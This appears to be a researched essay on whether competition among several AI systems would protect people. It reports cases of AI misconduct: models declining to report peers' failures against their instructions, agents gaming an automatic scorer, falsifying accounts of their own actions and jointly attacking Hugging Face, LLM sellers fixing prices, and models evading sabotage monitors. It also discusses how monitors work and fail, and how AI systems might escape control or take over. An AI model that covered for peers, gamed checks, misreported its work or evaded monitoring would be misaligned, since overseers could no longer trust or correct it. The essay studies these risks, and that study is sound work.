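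Potter has been more cautious about the models' motives than many of the headlines. She wrote that her team never claimed the models have a genuine motive to protect their peers, and that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome. But her team did invite readers to infer such a motive by suggesting that the cause might be "something resembling AI solidarity", as quoted in Fortune (2026).

A replication later in 2026 makes solidarity among machines a less likely explanation. It repeated the main experiments on five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and colleague, and confirmed that models favour colleagues they trust. The size of the effect was less stable, with rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 within 10 percentage points of the originals but those for Gemini 3 Flash more than 20 points away. The original researchers also got different numbers when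 they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged software, perhaps because Google had altered the model.

The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. Across four models, the human received about as much protection as the AI system. So the models were apparently not favoring AI systems over people, and may instead have learned to avoid harming whoever they assessed, even when their instructions required an honest assessment.

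In one family of models ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the larger ones generally protected peer models less, though the decline was uneven. Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective. In 99 per cent of the cases in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified ignoring them.

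An AI system that is supposed to check another but doesn't report its failures is about equally useless whether it stays silent out of kindness or collusion, but the remedy could be different. Developers might be able to train excessive kindness out of a model by teaching it that honest reporting is part of its job. That would not work on a system that was protecting its allies for the sake of a later plan.

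### Sellers that keep prices high

Markets provide a simple test of whether AI systems will cooperate at someone else's expense. When two sellers compete hard, prices fall toward costs and customers benefit. The sellers share a larger profit if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other and take its customers.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and could leave notes for itself, but the two could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating. Their prices nevertheless settled well above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions they came close to what a monopolist would charge. A second version included a reminder that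 lower prices usually sell more goods, which led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

The agents' written reasoning suggested that they were wary of starting a price war, and that wariness can be enough to keep prices high. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 in that round, but its rival responds, and from then on each earns 4 a round. The seller that undercut gains 8 once and loses 6 in every later round, so it ends up worse off if the market lasts at least two more rounds.

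AI systems can arrive at high prices without loyalty to one another or a secret agreement. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that learning programs much simpler than GPT-4 also do this, though only after hundreds of thousands of rounds. GPT-4, which could draw on what people have written about markets, needed far fewer.

In a simulation that the company Andon Labs published in February 2026, several AI models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Their instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed fixing prices, and its competitors agreed.

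These markets are small and artificial, and an instruction to do whatever it takes invites ruthless behaviour. The results still bear on the balancing argument because the sellers were real competitors within the game. Each could gain at the other's expense in any single round, but they still found it better to fix prices and take money from the customers. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) lists collusion among the ways markets could fail once AI agents negotiate copyright licences for authors and users. The same reasoning applies less well to a bid for power, because price-fixing depends on a next round in which the other party can retaliate, and a successful takeover might leave none.

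### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI systems acting together occurred by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed it for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that other agents were running at the same time, and set up a shared message board.

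Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of these were about how to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. On 11 July, hundreds of agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 eventually took part in the attack.

Many of the other 500 or so agents were not active on the board when the attack began, so not all of them declined to join. The 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand give a better measure of willingness. Over 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack, so at most about 50 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

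The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help with cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused altogether after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious. There is no sign that such an objection reached anyone who could act on it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 report.

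In the simple game of plotting and reporting, one report was enough to ruin a plot, so a plot with many members was very risky. But hundreds of agents joined this attack, and none of them stopped it. An agent's refusal protects no one unless the agent also tells a person, and that person notices and responds.

Besides exchanging tips, some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and some recruited agents whose budgets had nearly run out for these experiments. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents also duplicated work, overrode one another's decisions and in one case posted under another's name by mistake. After that, at least 19 agents began to use digital signatures to prove who had written a message, although one of them seems to have accepted a signature without checking it. The need for conspirators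 to verify one another, which is a large part of the theory of collusion, arose in practice within five days.

In other respects, the incident was far from collusion between rivals. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking the same test, so a general way to cheat would have helped them all, and no agent's owner stood to lose if another agent succeeded. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The incident is strong evidence that copies of a model cannot be relied on to restrain one another, but much weaker evidence about models from competing companies. However, Wijk and colleagues note reports that other companies' agents have improvised similar message boards.

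The agents were also mostly trying to fool a scoring program. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. In at least 7 per cent of the records, an agent had falsified the account of its own actions, but the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

### AI systems that catch other AI systems

In other experiments, AI systems have monitored one another as the balancing argument requires. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, in which GPT-4o looked for cheating by a more capable model on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. A weaker system can therefore catch a stronger one, at least when it can read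 the stronger one's reasoning. But that reasoning may not always reveal cheating. After the researchers trained a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention.

A second experiment included a monitor and an agent from rival developers. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, while a Claude model watched for sabotage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed both tasks unnoticed in 27 per cent of attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best monitor tested. Given one honest record and one record of sabotage, it would rate the sabotage as more suspicious 87 per cent of the time.

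Even an accurate monitor can be hard to use when misconduct is rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. People would have to investigate every alarm to find the roughly 9 per cent that were real, or hand that work to another AI system.

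The METR and Redwood investigators handed much of their work to AI systems because three people could not read over a thousand very long records in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A second copy, asked to review that case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the board had approved the action. Given the findings of Goel and colleagues, one would expect this from a model judging its own kind, but a single case cannot show that similarity was the cause.

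These experiments measured whether a model can detect misconduct. The researchers told the monitor what to look for, and it had nothing to gain by staying silent. Potter's experiments come closer to measuring whether a model will report what it finds, and their results depended heavily on the model and on its history with the system it was assessing.

### From today's tests to future rivals

Tests on current models are most useful for checking sweeping claims. Assigning a model to assess another does not ensure that it will report the other's failings, and the 90 per cent participation in the Hugging Face attack shows that large numbers alone do not guarantee that one system will raise the alarm. But models protected human employees about as much as other AI systems, and they caught most of the cheating when researchers asked them to look for it, so it would be equally wrong to say that AI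 systems naturally side with one another against people.

These tests provide much less evidence about how rivals behave when something serious is at stake. The models in Potter's scenarios assessed colleagues, and the Hugging Face attackers shared a developer and a goal. Only the sellers had opposed interests, and they were competing for simulated money. A closer test of the balancing argument would put agents from competing developers in a position to harm people together, give each a real advantage for exposing the other, and provide a reliable way to report. Researchers could then vary the reward to see how large it must be before one agent exposes the other.

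Even a good result from such a test could go out of date quickly. The rates at which Gemini 3 Flash protected other models changed by more than 20 percentage points within months, while its name stayed the same. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, as Anthropic has found with its own. With current models, this mainly makes the results less reliable, because the models may be acting out the scenario they infer the researchers want. The problem would be worse with a more capable, misaligned system. If it joined plots only when they were likely to succeed, it would report its partners in every test where success was impossible, and its record would look the same as a trustworthy system's.

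## Would a balance among AI systems protect people?

If several AI systems held one another back, none of them could rule the world alone. People might still be badly off, because each system would resist its rivals for its own sake. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively judge that people would be safer among several superintelligences than under one.

### One ally in ten

One argument for a balance is a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, so twenty independent systems would probably include at least one ally. Real systems would probably be somewhere between independent and identical, since models from different developers already make many of the same mistakes. If shared training gave all twenty the same values half the time, the chance of at least one ally would be about 49 per cent.

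One ally among twenty may not be enough, though. The table shows how the odds change if people need more.

| Allies needed, out of 20 | Chance if values are independent | Chance if all turn out alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |
| 11 (a majority) | less than one in a million | 10% |

The average number of allies is two in both columns. If the systems are independent, people will probably have a few allies but almost certainly not a majority. If people need five or more allies, they would do better to gamble on a single system.

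How many honest systems people need depends on the danger. One honest system can warn people about a plot, but it probably can't win a war against nineteen others. The argument for having many systems also weakens if a single hostile one can do fatal damage, for example by releasing a germ that the others cannot stop. Suppose alignment improved until each system had only a 1 per cent chance of being hostile. Relying on one system would then carry a 1 per cent risk, but with twenty independent systems, the chance that at least one was hostile would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

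Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might have influence even without allies who share their values, as small states do when they join coalitions. Suppose two rival AI systems each hold 45 per cent of the world's military strength and people hold the other 10 per cent. People could decide a contest between the systems, so both would have a reason to seek their support. But the systems could also make peace and divide people's share between themselves, as the colonising nations do in Ruthenis's story.

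### Why would AI systems and people fight?

Most conflicts of interest do not lead to war, because war destroys some of what the two sides want. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses this fact to examine a conflict between people and AI systems, treating each as one side. In the bargaining model of war, which he takes from political science, two sides compete for resources worth 1. If one side has a probability *p* of winning and war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, the two sides can expect

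p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d)

from fighting. These add up to 1 − d, which is less than 1, so some peaceful division always gives both sides more than war would. If the sides are equally strong and war would destroy 20 per cent, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both.

Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI systems put their chance of victory at 70 per cent and people put their own at 60 per cent. The AI systems then expect 0.56 from war and people expect 0.48. These add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both sides. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI systems, because test scores do not translate into chances of military victory and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always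 be obedient, and so put their own chance of victory close to 100 per cent.

The sides may also fail to reach a lasting agreement because one of them is growing stronger. Suppose people would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 10 per cent chance in ten years. If the resources are worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war today keeps 80 per cent of the resources in both periods, people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 from fighting now.

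If people keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first period, and only if the AI systems give up everything. In the second period, the AI systems could expect 0.72 from war, so they would leave people no more than 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to people, who would do better to attack at once. AI systems that foresaw this might strike first.

Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who found that rational rivals can often keep renegotiating if power shifts gradually. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and AI systems sometimes improve suddenly.

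A balance among AI systems does not stop them from outpacing people. If twenty systems improve at the same rate, they stay level with one another while the capability gap between them and people widens.

### Could legal rights make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. Corporations already have these rights, although they are not human and pursue goals of their own. AI systems have none of them, and the law lets their owners delete or retrain them at will. A misaligned system therefore has a reason to disable people before they disable it, and people have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs:

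| | AI systems attack | AI systems hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People hold back** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening to punish AI systems for violence would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down.

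Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI systems a right not to be shut down unnecessarily. This could make obedience better than rebellion for an AI system, even if people kept most of what it produced. But in their example, people must give the AI systems more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion, and must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the systems alone. Both are possible only if there is more than 4,000 to share. AI systems would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people lose exactly as much by keeping it as the systems gain.

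Trade is different because both sides gain. Courts could not enforce a contract not to start a war, since the losing side might not survive to sue, but they can enforce billions of small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new medicine. Each bargain gives both sides another reason to keep the peace.

Suppose peace also brings each side 100 a year from trade, starting now, and each year of delay reduces the value of a gain by 4 per cent. The trade is then worth 100 / 0.04, or 2,500, in total. This makes peace worth 5,500 to each side, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. If trade brings only 50 a year, peace is worth 4,250 and attacking is the better choice. Even at 100 a year, a side that expects the other to attack is better off attacking too, because holding back would leave it with nothing. Trade can make peace the best choice for two sides that trust each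 other, but it can't create that trust by itself.

Having several AI systems could help protect people, although Salib and Goldstein model only one AI side. If five systems traded with people and one attacked, the other four could lose a trading partner, so they would have a reason to defend people. Rights would also make punishment more effective, since a system that owns property can lose it.

All of this depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most powerful systems "may simply not need anything from humans", but they expect comparative advantage to keep trade worthwhile for longer than many people think. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can either do design work worth $100 or inspect ten solar panels, while a person can inspect one panel and do no useful design work. The system gives up $10 of design work for each panel it inspects, so it gains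 by paying a person anything less than $10 per panel, even though it could do the job ten times as fast.

This argument does not guarantee that the person can earn a living. If someone builds a robot that can inspect a panel for 1, nobody will pay a person more than 1 to do it, and that may not be enough to buy food. AI systems could add workers as fast as they could build them, while the number of human workers grows slowly.

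People who cannot earn a living can still live on what they own, as pensioners do, but only if someone enforces their property rights. Hanson and Dai disagree about whether AI systems would need property law among themselves. Even if AI systems did need it, they might respect one another's property but not people's. Legal rights give little protection if those with power ignore them. In 1832 the US Supreme Court upheld the Cherokee Nation's rights against the state of Georgia, but six years later the federal government drove most of the Cherokee from their land.

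### Harm from wars between AI systems

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see long, indecisive wars between AI systems as a special danger of a multipolar outcome. People could become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the systems wished them well.

People face the risk from a single superintelligence once, but a balance among several systems can break down in any year. Suppose a balance carries a 2 per cent risk each year of a war that kills everyone. People's chance of surviving would fall to 10 per cent after about 114 years, which is no better than their chance with a single system in the thought experiment. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, this would take about 2,300 years. Even the higher risk might be worth accepting if people could use the first few decades to reduce it.

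Wars between AI systems could also be less restrained than wars between states. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can limit a war without negotiating if some limits are obvious to both, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein points out that these limits work best when the two sides are alike. A government that spares enemy cities hopes the enemy will spare its cities in return. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and biological weapons would not harm them, so they would gain little from the limits that protect people.

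Goldstein makes this point about wars between AI systems and people, but it also applies to wars between AI systems. Two AI systems could easily agree to spare each other's data centres, because both have them. Neither would have the same reason to ask the other to spare a human city, unless the systems served human governments. Some data centres are also inside cities, so an attack on a rival's computers could kill many people.

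Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities. AI systems could have their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any fighting would have a recognisable front line. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a "price list" of retaliation. A modern list might match each human city to a cluster of computers. This would deter only systems that valued those computers highly and could not copy themselves elsewhere.

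Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a multipolar outcome is safer if lasting conflict is rare. The bargaining model partly supports the hope that it would be, since well-informed AI systems that can make binding agreements have little reason to fight one another. But binding agreements would also help them collude against people.

### A peace that leaves people out

In the bargaining model, a side's share of a peaceful settlement depends on how well it could fight. Suppose people would have a 1 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed 20 per cent of the world's resources. In a peaceful division they could get anything from 0.8 to about 21 per cent, because the AI systems might give up a good deal to avoid the damage. But the stronger side loses less in a war as the gap in power widens, and Goldstein notes that people who step on anthills run almost no risk. If the AI systems could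 win while destroying only 0.1 per cent of the resources, people's share would be about 1 per cent.

People might live well on a small share of a very rich world. If output grew a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it would be ten times today's entire world output. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy run by software copies of human minds, which doubles every month or so. He expects most ordinary people to stop working and live comfortably on their investments, although they own only part of the economy.

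Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems would leave people even the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In a September 2024 essay, he considered the argument that a superintelligence could spare this sunlight because it is less than a billionth of what the Sun gives off. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, for $77, which is roughly the same fraction of his fortune. Arnault could easily afford it but would not necessarily hand it over.

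Paul Christiano has argued in similar debates that even a very slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them, because doing so would take so few resources. With several systems, it is more likely that at least one would have this concern. If twenty equal systems divided the world's resources and one of them cared about people, it would hold 5 per cent. It could offer the others part of its share in exchange for leaving the Earth alone. That would be enough to protect people as long as the others kept the bargain and did not ask for more than it had.

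### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control even if AI systems remained evenly matched and obeyed the law. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to consider what people want. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices might have less influence.

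Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to lead to losses in others. For example, a company that no longer needs human workers could use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that depends on taxes from such companies would be inclined to listen. Governments with large oil revenues already tend to need their citizens' consent less than governments that rely on income tax.

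The computer scientist Andrew Critch told a more extreme version in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his "production web" stories, companies automate because those that do grow faster. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and become too fast and complicated for people to regulate. They eventually use up or destroy things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No system seizes power, and shutting down one company would not help, because another would take its place.

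A small difference in growth is enough to start this process. Suppose a company that lets AI systems make all its decisions grows by 30 per cent a year, while an equally large rival that waits for human approval grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years the first company is about five times as large as the second. Investors could move their money to the first company because it grows faster, even if they have no objection to human control.

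Christiano replied to Critch that such a disaster would require AI systems that fail to do what their owners want. If a company's AI managers are loyal, its owners can let them run the company at full speed without giving up control. The owners still receive the profits and can tell the managers to stop when the air becomes hard to breathe. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a similar objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could make each AI system faithful to its users at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them of the danger and act on their behalf.

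These replies answer part of the worry. Loyal AI systems would make it much harder for owners to lose control of their companies by accident. But they would do less for people who own no companies and can no longer sell their labour. Loyalty also does not prevent pollution that harms everyone if each company gains by polluting and bears only a small part of the damage. Loyal systems might help their owners negotiate a limit, but the owners would still have to agree on one and enforce it.

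The replies also assume much more than the balancing argument, which was meant to work even if no AI system was benevolent. Christiano and Greenblatt expect people to keep control because their AI systems serve them faithfully, whereas in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment only about two systems in twenty would even share people's values.

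## Could people keep AI systems evenly matched on purpose?

The leading AI systems are close in ability because several companies have had similar ideas and similar access to chips. Nobody planned this, and it may not last. Some people want governments and developers to preserve the balance deliberately, while others want the more careful side to build a bigger lead. By December 2026, the United States was pursuing a little of both.

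### Giving everyone the model

The simplest way to keep AI systems evenly matched is to publish the best one. If the leading developer released the weights (the numbers that training produces) of each new model, anyone with enough chips could run it, and nobody would have a better model for long. Altman had something like this in mind in 2015 when he expected "many, many AIs" to stop bad actors. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, similarly argued in July 2024 that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can check bad actors because they have more computing power.

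Zuckerberg concedes that open release gives people the same models but leaves them with different numbers of chips. Someone with a thousandth of a company's chips can run only a thousandth as many copies. He considers this a safeguard, and it is one if the owners of the most chips are well-intentioned.

The main objection is misuse, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can retrain a model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, notes that safety advocates have long warned about models that people can download and customise. Suppose 5,000 groups can run a model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of using it for an attack that nobody can stop. The chance of at least one such attack is about 39 per cent a year. If only five companies had the model, each with the same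 1 in 10,000 chance, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 0.05 per cent.

Supporters of open release can answer that defenders get the model too and may be able to use it to stop the attack. This argument is more convincing for software, where the same model can find and repair flaws, than for a new disease. Even with software, users have to install the repairs before attackers exploit the flaws. A developer could give defenders a head start by publishing the weights six months late, but then the public would always be six months behind.

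### Limits built into chips

Special hardware might let a developer share a model without giving up control of it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe one design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This processor could certify, for example, that a training run used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing anything else about the run. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule. If someone tampered with the case, the device would wipe its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. One country could then run another's best model in private, but could not copy it or remove its safeguards.

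*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists seven ways to stop one state from getting too far ahead of the others, including several kinds of cap. States could cap the compute that goes into any one model. They could cap total data-centre capacity, which requires only good records of where chips go. They could also cap scores on capability tests, but this requires tests that nobody can cheat. Other options are to expect the leader to share its models, or to agree not to build much larger armed forces. States could also give each bloc the power to switch off much of the others' computing capacity. They wouldn't expect to use this veto often, but a state that was falling behind could threaten to use it to bargain for slower progress or access to the technology.

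Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that algorithmic progress would continue under a cap on compute. If one state's software efficiency triples each year, after three years a training run at the cap achieves what once took 27 times as much compute. If a rival's efficiency only doubles each year, its gain is eightfold, so the first state gets 3.4 times as much out of the same permitted run. A state with more chips overall could also run more AI systems as researchers and improve its software faster still. Aarne and Petrie think a cap might still slow this feedback enough to keep the situation stable, especially if states also capped total computing capacity.

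States would also have to trust the devices. Rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 had been sabotaged. Inspections at this rate might deter a secret training run, which needs many chips, but a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a model.

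The politics may be harder than the engineering, because the leading state would have to give up a very large advantage. It might prefer a narrower promise, such as not to develop anything that could defeat other states' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy its rivals for long, since the rivals might be too far behind to bargain by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared.

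### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Aarne and Petrie compare their veto to a more violent proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. If one state tries to reach superintelligence alone, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference, go on to cyberattacks and, if those fail, bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major powers are already in this position, because large data centres are vulnerable and hard to hide. It recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far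 from cities.

MAIM would keep states level by holding back the leader, so the followers would not need to catch up. Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage is believable. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other were clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

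But unlike a nuclear strike, an intelligence explosion may be hard to recognise from outside, because an AI system that has begun to improve itself may look like any other work in a data centre. Rivals could attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. Sabotage may also only delay the leader. If each successful attack delayed the leader by two months, a state seven months behind would need four to catch up, and the leader would strengthen its defences after the first.

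Defenders of MAIM can reply that states could settle some of this by negotiation, as the nuclear powers did when they agreed on inspections and hotlines. A threat of attack can also deter without being certain. A government might hold back from a project that had a one-in-three chance of provoking an attack on its territory. The threat would not restrain a misaligned system that had already escaped its owner's control and did not care about the territory.

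### Slowing down together

Developers could also agree to slow down. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). The signatories acknowledged that each company faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

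On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for cooperation across the industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, paying users of their chatbots sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but argue that competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to do so. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

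In his second essay, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei says he wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to build the next one (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

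A mandatory waiting period between generations of AI systems could narrow the capability gap, though it would not change who is ahead. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last and takes four months to build. A follower four months behind then trails by a factor of two. If everyone must wait three months between generations, each generation takes seven months, and a follower four months behind trails by a factor of only about 1.5 (2 to the power 4/7). The real effect would be smaller, because developers could continue research with older models while they waited.

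Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. This could narrow the gap between systems more directly, because a leader that reached a threshold would have to stop until it had that proof, and its followers could catch up in the meantime.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and start-ups cannot. If he is right, pacing could leave fewer competitors to check one another. Congress could exempt small developers, but some of those developers release the downloadable models that worry safety advocates.

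By early December none of this had become law. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but it does not limit how fast they may develop AI. On 3 December they set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027.

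Talks between the United States and China have not produced such a limit either. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a new dialogue on superintelligence. It includes a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

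### The case for a wider lead

A cautious developer can slow down without falling behind only if its lead is long enough. Suppose American developers have to wait 90 days before each new generation, Chinese developers do not, and each wait shortens the American lead by the full 90 days. A lead of seven months, the average from 2023 to 2025, would disappear during the third wait. A two-year lead would last through eight waits. On this view, people who want careful AI development should want the more careful side to be far ahead.

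This is Amodei's position. He rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The National quotes him as saying that the United States can "get the best of both worlds" by regulating its own developers while denying China advanced chips, the machines that make them and remote access to data centres. He also wants better protection against theft and distillation. The two parts of the plan depend on each other. Export controls give American industry more time, but no company can use that time if an American rival is a few weeks behind. Domestic rules would make that rival wait too.

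American policy has been less consistent. On 16 November the government tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as countries where shipments of these chips now need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. But the government licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Trump has suggested allowing sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

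Widening the lead conflicts with maintaining balance, because the leader could keep racing or use its margin to dominate instead of slowing down. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead responsibly encourages others to race, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it. China's commerce ministry responded to the November rule by threatening countermeasures, two days before the leaders met to discuss cooperation.

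A leading state could try to reassure its rivals, which Patell and Guest call restraint. It might publicly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, and write respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Patell and Guest identify two weaknesses in such promises. The state makes the promise when it has little to gain by breaking it, but must keep it once breaking it could bring enormous power. The officials who made the promise may also no longer be in charge by then. Patell and Guest answer that restraint doesn't have to remove all doubt, because rivals are already unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, and a little more confidence might be enough to keep them from starting a war.

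Export controls might eventually help preserve a balance. Petrie and colleagues expect them to increase demand for secure chips that can prove their location, a step towards hardware that could enforce an agreement between states.

### What equal ability leaves out

Even if one of these policies made ten AI systems equally capable, they might not check one another. Without different training, they could all miss the same danger. Several of the proposals would make it harder to keep their training different. Open release and agreements to share the leader's model both spread copies of one model. A single international project, another of Aarne and Petrie's seven options, would make the member states equal by leaving them with one frontier AI system to share. Buying from several developers is not enough either, since their models make many of the same mistakes. A government that wanted an independent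 monitor could measure how much the monitor's mistakes overlap with those of the system it would watch, and pay developers to train on different data.

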